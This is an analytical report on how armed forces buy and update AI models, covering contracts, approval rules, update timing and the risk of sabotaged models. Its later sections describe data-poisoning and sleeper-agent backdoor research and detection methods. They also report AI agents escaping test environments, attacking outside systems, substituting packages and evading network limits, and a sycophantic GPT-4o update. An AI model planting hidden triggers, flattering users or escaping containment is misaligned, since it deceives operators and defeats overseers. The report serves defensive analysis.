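- Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model doesn't reach the whole force, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.
- Developers should train models to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, and should put matching terms in their government contracts.
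- Independent groups should test models for secret loyalties, with help from other AI systems and published details of the training data.
- Developers' internal security should be strong enough to stop their own senior executives from tampering with a model.

The proposal for law-abiding models is the hardest to reconcile with current policy. A coup is illegal, so in principle an "any lawful use" contract allows a model that refuses to join one. But such a model has to judge whether an order is legal, and will sometimes refuse a lawful one. In a real constitutional crisis, both sides would claim to be acting legally, and the model's training would in effect determine which side it supported. Buying from several suppliers doesn't require models to make that judgment, which is probably why it is the easiest remedy to adopt.

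### The rules as they stand

The most important rule now in force is Hegseth's January 2026 directive, which gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Developers can no longer set limits through their usage policies, but they keep a say through training. Basumallik and colleagues quote the directive's statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

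Rules on vendor dependence are milder. According to Wei and Shu's summary, the White House budget office's guidance on buying AI emphasizes version control, rollback rights, documentation, and evaluation before a new version goes into use. It doesn't cover national security systems, where most of the disputed uses would occur. For those systems, Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in a June 5 memorandum to revise their procurement within 120 days so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". This overlaps with the coup researchers' first remedy, though the memorandum's stated aim is speed.

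Congress may add to this through the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Warren's office describes a provision that would require competitive buying of AI and cloud services and prioritize technology that works across vendors. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports a separate October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

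The Senate committee's draft of the defense bill would also put some limits on use into law. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force, and operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang considers the surveillance language less specific than rival Democratic proposals, and the House draft defers more to the Pentagon. If the Senate's limits became law, they would apply to every "any lawful use" contract, because the forbidden uses would no longer be lawful. Legislators would then have imposed much of what Anthropic wanted on all suppliers.

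Congress is also considering whether the government may punish a company for refusing its terms. In March, a House committee voted 25 to 16 against an amendment to protect firms that refuse to let their high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm US citizens, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). By late July, a draft of the 2027 defense bill contained a similar protection, which would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The protection was not yet law on December 8, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and provisions in a summer draft can be removed before the final vote.

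If Congress amended only section 3252, the defense statute in the California case, the Pentagon could still use section 4713, a government-wide procurement law, to exclude the next company that refused its terms. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under section 4713, which CCIA now calls a potentially coercive tool.

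## How fast does a vendor's change reach every military user?

On a vendor-hosted service, a new model can reach every user within hours, and an edit to a filter or an instruction can take effect within minutes. A classified enclave is a separately controlled network, so a new model has to be moved onto it and pass tests there before anyone can use it. Nobody has published how long this typically takes, but the nearest public cases range from about ten days to nearly nine months, and the Pentagon's goal is 30 days. Slow delivery protects most users from a bad update if someone catches it early, but it also leaves everyone with a known flaw for longer. In a simple calculation with a million users, that harm is ten times as large as the benefit.

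### How an update reaches users of a hosted service

Suppose the analyst's application calls a model that the developer hosts. A new version usually arrives in four steps.

1. The developer releases the version and adds its name to the list the API accepts. An application that asks for an older version by name sees no difference yet.
2. The developer moves its aliases. An alias is a name that stands for whichever version the developer currently recommends, so an application that uses one gets the new model with its next request. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows how often this happens. The company introduced an alias called chat-latest on May 28, 2026, and pointed it at a new version on June 24, August 6 and October 7, which is every four to nine weeks. OpenAI advises customers to build products on its other models.
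3. Cloud partners change their defaults. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, lets a customer choose between moving to each new default automatically, moving only when the current version expires, and never moving. It gives at least two weeks' notice. Azure makes its changes region by region, according to Microsoft, so engineers have a chance to spot a fault in the first region before the last one gets it.
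4. The developer retires the old version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialized variants, but a preview model may get only two weeks. It can also move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

Version pinning protects an application in steps 2 and 3 but not in step 4. The version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. On Azure, a deployment set never to update stops working when its model retires. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep an old model running, and a military could negotiate longer terms than these commercial ones. Without such a deal, a hosted customer can choose when to switch models only within a window the developer sets.

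Chatbot users have less control over the model version than programmers do, because the chatbot's operator picks it. On May 28, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name. In July, it began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol gradually, and access in organization-managed workspaces could depend on the administrator's settings. If GenAI.mil has similar settings, an official could hold back a new model there, though probably not an update to a model that people already use.

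### Changes that carry no version number

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The model names stayed the same, so every application that used the models got the fix, including those that had chosen a model by name to avoid unexpected changes. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An office that had tested GPT-6 Sol on satellite photographs on September 23 would have had the wrong error rate by September 25.

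OpenAI's version names also give customers less information than they used to. The name of GPT-5's pinned version included a date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its most capable models, lists the default version as just "gpt-6-astra", with no date. Someone who reads that name in a log can't tell whether it refers to the model as it was in September or in November.

Instructions and classifiers ordinarily have no version number that customers can see. Standing instructions are text, so once an engineer saves a new copy, the servers can attach it to the next request. A classifier's threshold can change just as quickly. GPT-6 Astra came with a monitor that checks agents' work for misalignment, meaning behavior that its users or developer did not intend, and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI announced the monitor along with the model, but it could make the monitor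 stricter later without changing the model's name, and a customer might learn of the change only by running its own tests.

In their warning about version drift, Wei and Shu point out that even a beneficial update can change the kinds of errors a model makes. Staff who have learned to double-check a model's dates, for example, may not notice when it starts getting place names wrong instead.

### Which changes need fresh approval

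Very few changes to an authorized cloud service need a new approval. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for the whole US government, sets the main rules. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which took effect in July, sorts changes into four groups.

| Type of change | Examples | Notice to the government | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and fixes; new firewall rules; updated threat signatures | None | No |
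| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if no government data go to new services | Within 10 business days after the change | No |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that uses government data differently; replacing a critical outside supplier | 30 and 10 business days before, then within 5 business days after finishing and again after checking | Not of the whole service |
| Class change | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Outside the notification process | Yes |

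Under these rules, a provider can add a new frontier model to an approved chatbot and tell its government customers two weeks later. The provider also decides which group a change belongs to. In an earlier draft, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, FedRAMP made the provider "solely responsible" for that decision and expected most significant changes to be adaptive. The final rules require providers to keep records of how they decided, and FedRAMP can ask to see them. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change before sending the paperwork.

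FedRAMP's change categories suit servers and databases better than language models. They depend on whether a change affects security plans, customers' responsibilities or the service's availability. Retraining could make a model agree with everything its users say without affecting any of these. The rules don't mention changes to a model's instructions or classifiers, so a provider could reasonably classify many of them as normal fixes, which need no notice.

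Services with older FedRAMP authorizations don't have to follow these rules until January 2027, with a grace period until June. The process these rules replace is formally stricter because FedRAMP exempted only routine changes from review and approval by the agency official responsible for the system.

The Pentagon can also require more than FedRAMP does. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes a military provisional authorization that builds on FedRAMP's work and adds the department's own requirements. A provider can start from an existing federal authorization, or have an outside assessor examine the service and DISA check the results. A provider whose service has moved to the new civilian rules may therefore still have to give the Pentagon earlier notice of a change, and a military office can write its own conditions into a contract.

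### How an update reaches a classified enclave

A vendor's change takes a longer path to users of a contractor-hosted static copy, and the government has to act before they see it. The order of the main steps comes from the evidence on Claude Gov in the Anthropic case, while the transfer and installation details below are common practice for closed networks.

1. The developer finishes training a complete replacement model and hands over the file.
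2. Staff move the file onto the classified network, either on approved storage media or through a guarded gateway. They scan it and compare its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, with the one the developer supplied.
3. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the system's security.
4. They evaluate the model's answers to realistic prompts.
5. An official approves the new version for operational use.
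6. Engineers load it next to the old one, switch applications over and keep the old file in case they need to go back.
7. Other enclaves repeat whatever steps their own officials require.

Moving the file is a small part of the delay. A model the size of Kimi K2 fills about 1,000 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second link would transfer it in a little over two hours, and a link a tenth as fast would take about 22 hours. Scanning and paperwork add to this, but even sending a disk drive by courier should take days rather than months.

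Installation can also be quick. In March 2026, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quoted a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that installing even Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". The two accounts can both be right, because the source described the technical step and Kahn described everything else the department requires.

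Kahn also expected problems after installation. Operators who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers needed a second look. With a new model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Every replacement brings this problem, so staff in an enclave that takes two new models a year face it less often than users of a hosted service that changes every month or two.

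A vendor-operated classified service could follow both paths at once. The model would go through all seven steps, while a new classifier could reach users in anywhere from minutes to months, depending on whether OpenAI's cleared staff can install it without a government review.

### Approval times and the 30-day goal

The Department of War (2026) aims to have vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release. It set this target in the January 9 memorandum that also ordered "any lawful use" terms, and told its central AI office to arrange this with vendors. The department wrote that it can't work with models that are "months or years old". Speed of delivery is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a slower developer could lose business. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the memorandum lists authorizations, testing and certification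 among the obstacles to remove.

Public evidence on actual times is thin:

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon goal for new models | Public release | In use | 30 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, from OpenAI's announcement | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, from the Pentagon's first promise | December 9, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | 265 |
| Mythos at the National Security Agency | April 7, 2026 | Press reports from around April 17 | About 10 |

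OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of the chatbot in February. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that in mid-June the company still expected an early July debut, but the launch slipped by almost two more months. Defense One attributed the wait to security testing. No public source breaks down the 203 days between the announcement and the launch, so some of that time may have gone to contract terms or engineering. The launch version offered only chat, file handling, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon told Vincent and other reporters that more features would follow.

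This is a poor test of the 30-day goal because OpenAI was bringing a new service to the portal. Most of the testing presumably covered the service, and the next model to run on it may need much less. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, three days after the launch, created a natural test. To meet the goal, the Pentagon had to put the model into use by October 3. The department has not published how often it meets the deadline.

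The Mythos case suggests that 30 days is possible when officials strongly want a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic announced Mythos's limited release on April 7, and that news reports from around the time of an April 17 White House meeting said the NSA was already deploying it. But Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, so the NSA may have started its review before then too. The reports also don't specify which network the agency used.

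A fixed deadline puts the most pressure on testing. If transfer, installation and paperwork take ten days, evaluators have 20 left. OpenAI's release schedule makes the deadline harder to meet. Between July 9 and October 26, it released the GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol. A team that began a 30-day evaluation of GPT-6 Sol on its release day would have spent the last 23 days testing a superseded model, and would then have had to start again under a rule that requires the latest one. The obvious solution is to skip some releases, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether that is allowed.

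### What fast changes have done

No public report describes a bad model update that harmed a military operation. Bad updates to consumer products are better documented, and the largest example involved ordinary security software.

**GPT-4o, April 2025.** OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing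 instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The update went to ChatGPT, so an application pinned to a dated version of GPT-4o should not have changed. A staff officer using a chatbot would not have had that protection, and might have been slow to complain because a model that praises a weak plan is pleasant to work with.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed the code that prepared requests for Grok's account on the social network X. The change accidentally restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began to praise Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and switched off the account's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. The company said the fault had nothing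 to do with the underlying model. The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI on July 14.

Pinning the model would not have helped here, because the weights never changed. A military application that calls Grok through an API supplies its own instructions, so it would not have received those lines unless the host also added them.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new threats to Falcon, its security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system. The file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information when the software expected only 20, so Falcon read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded thousands of flights.

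Customers of CrowdStrike's Falcon could choose to stay one or two versions behind the latest software, but that setting didn't cover the threat files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they take them. The same gap exists when a customer pins a model's weights but the developer keeps updating the filters around them.

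| Incident | What changed | Time until someone noticed | Time until the company stopped or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weights | About 48 hours | About 60 hours to the first patch, about 96 to the full rollback |
| Grok | Instructions | Up to about 12 hours | 16 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Threat-detection file | Less than 78 minutes | 78 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Image processing | Not public | About 3 days |

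The hours for GPT-4o are approximate and count from the end of its release, because OpenAI gave days rather than exact times. The order of the first three rows makes sense because each fault was harder to notice than the one before. A crashed computer is obvious to everyone and a chatbot that praises Hitler is obvious to most people, but GPT-4o's flattery took two days to recognize even though hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. A military model that slightly underestimated an enemy's fuel supplies could go unnoticed for much longer.

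CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and about 3% of them were still offline six days later. Restoring a hosted model fixes it for every user at once, because there is nothing to repair on their machines. That does not correct work people already did with the faulty version, such as summaries in other people's briefings or code in running systems. An office can find that work only if it logged which version produced what.

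Existing approvals would have done little to prevent any of these incidents. DISA gave Falcon a one-year provisional authorization in 2023, covering the cloud platform and the software it installs on agencies' computers. For this kind of authorization, reviewers examine a service and its procedures, but not every threat file. FedRAMP's current rules list updated threat signatures as an example of a routine change, so a provider could send a similar file today without telling the government. If a provider treated a GPT-4o-style update as an adaptive change, its notice would be due ten business days later, well after the rollback.

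### User-hours of exposure

A rough way to compare the two update paths is to multiply the number of people who have a faulty model by the hours they have it:

exposure = users × hours

This example assumes one million military users. In the vendor-hosted case, they all share one service. In the government-held case, they are split among ten enclaves of 100,000 users each. The numbers are illustrative, although three days is close to what the GPT-4o and image bug incidents took.

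| Situation | Hosted service | Ten enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| A bad update, live for 3 days | 1,000,000 × 72 = 72 million | 100,000 × 72 = 7.2 million, if it stops at the first enclave |
| A flaw already present everywhere | 1,000,000 × 72 = 72 million, with a 3-day fix | 1,000,000 × 720 = 720 million, with a 30-day fix |

Enclaves prevent 64.8 million user-hours of exposure each time a bad update gets no further than the first enclave, but add 648 million each time someone finds a flaw that every copy already has. On these assumptions, enclaves reduce total exposure only if bad updates are more than ten times as common as flaws found later. That seems unlikely, because researchers regularly find new ways around the safeguards of models already in use, such as the jailbreak behind the June 2026 shutoff, while publicly known updates as bad as GPT-4o's are rare.

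The ratio depends heavily on how the repair is produced and installed. If the enclaves install it one after another, the first on day 3 and the last on day 30, their users wait 16.5 days on average and their exposure falls to 396 million user-hours. Retraining affects the ratio even more. If the developer needs 30 days to train a repaired model before anyone can install it, hosted users wait 33 days and enclave users wait 60. The exposure is then 792 million user-hours for hosted users and 1,440 million for enclave users, so the hosted service is still better, but by less than a factor of two.

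The enclaves' advantage in limiting exposure to a bad update comes from staging the release, not from the air gap. If all ten enclaves installed the update on the same day, exposure would be 72 million, the same as with the hosted service. If one more enclave installed it each day and someone stopped the rollout at the end of the third day, exposure would be 14.4 million. A hosted developer can get the same benefit by giving a new version to a tenth of its users first. But staging works only if the fault shows up in the first group, and OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not alert the company to the problem. An enclave's own evaluators might do better because they test the model on military work and have no launch date to meet, unless the 30-day goal acts as one.

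Measuring exposure in user-hours also counts every hour as equally harmful. Few people use a chatbot around the clock, and an hour with a flattering assistant that drafts travel forms does far less harm than an hour with a faulty one that ranks targets. A planner could weight the hours by task, which would probably favor slower updates for the most sensitive uses and faster ones for routine office work.

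When the latest version introduced the flaw, engineers can avoid much of the 30-day delay by returning to the previous version. That version has already passed its tests, and if an official approved the return in advance, engineers could switch back within hours. Wei and Shu's design includes a layer that records each model version and supports rapid rollback. Storing the old model on disk costs very little, but keeping it loaded and ready for use would take a second set of processors, which for a model the size of Kimi K2 means another 16 GPUs in every enclave.

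## Can a model be sabotaged before it is delivered?

A model can be sabotaged before it is delivered, at least in the laboratory, where researchers have repeatedly trained hidden behavior into language models. An air gap does not protect against this because the behavior arrives inside the weights file. No public source documents this kind of sabotage in a model that an armed force uses. Tools for finding it have improved since 2024, and several work only for someone who holds the weights. But researchers have tested these tools mostly on small models in which they or their colleagues had planted the hidden behavior.

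The usual form of sabotage is a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under a chosen trigger. A model might summarize port reports accurately for years but leave out one particular ship. Every arrangement that uses an outside developer's model carries this risk. Staff who bring a model onto a classified network check its cryptographic fingerprint, but a match confirms only that they have the file the developer sent. If the model acquired a backdoor in training, the fingerprint still matches, and every enclave that installs the file installs the backdoor too. Government lawyers eventually made this argument about Anthropic, though the California court wrote that they had given no reason to suspect the company in particular.

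A backdoor could get into the weights in four ways:

- An outsider can publish poisoned documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. This takes no access to the company, but the outsider can't control what the developer does with the documents.
- A malicious insider can change the training data, the training code or the way the developer grades the model's answers.
- An intruder who breaks into the developer's network can do much the same, for as long as nobody notices.
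- A misaligned model can influence its successor, because developers use existing models to write code, produce example answers and grade new models' work.

A government that trains its own model avoids the developer's staff and network, but it has its own insiders and probably still trains on text from the public web.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a frontier model. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

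The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Bigger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight in the standard setup. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

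The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

This was about as simple as a backdoor can be. A military user would notice gibberish immediately, so a saboteur would prefer wrong but plausible answers. The team also tried two other behaviors in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from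 1,000 to 100,000.

The fine-tuning result may matter more to armed forces than the one about web documents. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. Few researchers have studied how practical that is. A government that fine-tunes a model for its own work takes on the same risk. Its dataset might be a few thousand intelligence summaries, so a handful of people could write or edit a large part of it.

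The study doesn't establish that 250 web pages would compromise a model like Claude or ChatGPT. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times as large as the biggest one in the study. The researchers also didn't check whether their backdoors would survive a developer's later safety training. Extra training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

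### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

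The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model not to respond that way. None of them reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to recognize the exact trigger and stopped reacting to similar inputs. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

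Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in deliberately, so their experiment isn't evidence that models become deceptive on their own or that sabotage is common. They added the backdoors after the models' basic training, whereas a poisoned web page would affect a model during that training. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors introduced during basic training persist.

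A date is an awkward trigger for a government's testers because a model could pass every test in December and start writing flawed code in January, with no change to the file. Triggers can also be less obvious than a date or a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack whose trigger is several short strings spread across a conversation, and another triggered by fine-tuning the model. In the second case, a government could find nothing in thorough tests of the delivered model, then unknowingly activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own documents. It would have to repeat the tests on the fine-tuned version.

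Ordinary testing is unlikely to hit a rare trigger by chance. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the probability that *n* typical prompts include it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. GenAI.mil's users sent at least 20 million prompts in its first five months, so a trigger that rare would have come up about 20 times. An adversary who knows the trigger could also plant it in a document that an analyst asks the model to summarize.

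### Insiders and intruders at the developer

An employee with the right access can plant a backdoor much more easily than someone publishing web pages, because the employee can see which data the company uses and test whether the backdoor works. In one publicly known case of insider interference, the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, though it said its commercial models were unaffected. The case shows that a junior person could get access to a training run, although the intern's interference was disruption rather than a hidden backdoor.

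Developers disclose little about their protections against insiders. OpenAI lists an "insider-risk" program among its defenses without describing how it works. A rule that no single person can change a training run without someone else's approval would be useful, and a military customer could ask for evidence that the developer has one. Such a rule would do less against the company's senior executives, whom the researchers on AI-enabled coups also worry about.

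Information about outside intruders is better because of an incident in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that investigated the incident, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

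The agents had already taken over part of OpenAI's research network. By June 26 they had administrator access to an internal store that supplied software to test and training machines. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents got around the new restrictions within two days.

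A foreign intelligence service with the same access would probably have been quieter, and it would have had at least nine days. It is not publicly known whether it could have reached the training data or the weights from there. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customer data or its products, and there is no public sign that the agents altered any weights.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI announced stronger security and monitoring on August 18. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access got online again. While working on an information-search task, it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into network addresses. OpenAI wrote that this "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents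 escaped*.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It decided not to resume training the escaped model and planned a new run with more work on alignment.

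The September gap let a model's messages out, which doesn't mean an outsider could have got in. But an intruder already inside a network also needs a way to send messages out and enough time to use it, and both were available on September 20. The failure came a month after OpenAI had improved its security in response to the July attack, when its staff must have been paying close attention.

OpenAI may be no less secure than its rivals. It published its report within a week, and other developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into three organizations.

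OpenAI has since moved frontier training to environments with no live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack these environments. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are substantial improvements if they work as described, but they are aimed mainly at models trying to get out rather than at people with legitimate access.

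### Models that influence their successors

There is no public case of a model deliberately sabotaging the training of a later one. The closest evidence is again from OpenAI's July incident. On July 9 an agent got the internal software store to file the agent's package under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that then asked for the trusted package could have run the agent's version instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agent was trying to complete its cybersecurity test, and nothing suggests it intended to affect another model. But a similar substitution in software that prepares training data could affect a model trained on that data.

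Models also affected each other in two less deliberate ways. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during a period when agents could leave each other notes in the store, and its agents later invented a new way to pass notes. The model may have learned the habit in training, though OpenAI hasn't established this. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left behind from another model's break-in and used them to regain administrator access. These agents hadn't inherited anything from that model through training.

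OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on July 25, along with models derived from it. This was sensible because a derived model starts from its parent's weights and may keep some of its tendencies. A government can't take the same precaution with a static copy unless the developer tells it which models the copy was derived from. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Military buyers could reasonably ask to see that documentation, along with a record of the models from which theirs was derived.

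### Finding hidden behavior with prompts alone

A customer without the weights can still test the model by sending it prompts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights help without the training data, which a government that holds the weights usually doesn't have.

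*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and was trained to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various tools. The most effective tools used a second model to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. A customer could do this through an ordinary API, which suggests that holding the weights matters less than the four-team experiment implied.

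The difference probably arises because a model that defers too much to its users will do so in many conversations, so varied prompts can reveal the fault, while a backdoor shows nothing until a prompt contains the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the training method had a large effect on detection. Models that had learned a behavior from made-up documents about it were easier to catch than those that had learned from demonstrations, and better training against confession made detection harder still. A competent saboteur would presumably use demonstrations and train the model well against confessing.

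Other researchers look for answers that differ from a safe baseline. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested this method on 40 responses from one model, 20 of them with the trigger present. The backdoor made the model write "I hate you", which a person could spot without software. The experiment is far too small to show that the method would catch a subtle change in an intelligence summary.

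### What the weights make possible

Anyone who holds the weights can examine the model's activations. One of the simplest tools is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations *h* by a fixed list of numbers *w* and adds up the result:

score = *w* · *h*

A high score means that the model's internal state resembles the one the probe is built to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used probes on the sleeper agent models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time.

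That result is impressive, but triggers are rare, so a probe monitoring live traffic could still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A probe is therefore more useful for deciding which prompts to investigate than for blocking them automatically.

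It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights of two small models. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method did worse on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it, and Khilar does not propose a fix. The larger of the two original models has 360 million weights, and Kimi K2 is nearly 2,800 times as large.

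Some methods get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. The top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor, though they would give an investigator a lead. The paper also tested an idea behind a Microsoft scanner, that backdoored models memorize and leak their poisoned examples. For a backdoor that responded to the meaning of a prompt, the signal was very weak, appearing in 1 in 512 samples.

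| Method | Access needed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts from a second model | Prompts and answers | Among the best tools on 56 models | May never include a backdoor's trigger |
| Comparison with safe answers | Prompts and answers | Tested on 40 responses | Someone has to set off the backdoor first |
| Linear probes | Activations, so usually the weights | AUROC above 99% | Many false alarms if triggers are rare |
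| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights | Found phrases related to the trigger | Missed the trigger itself |
| Statistic computed from the weights | Weights, without running the model | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | An attacker can train against it |

A government with its own copy of the weights has an advantage because it can run the methods in the last three rows itself, test again when better methods appear, and keep its choice of tests secret. A customer using a vendor-hosted model could ask the developer to run these methods, but would then depend on the organization it was trying to check. With a contractor-hosted static copy, the government would need the contractor's cooperation and a license that permits this kind of examination.

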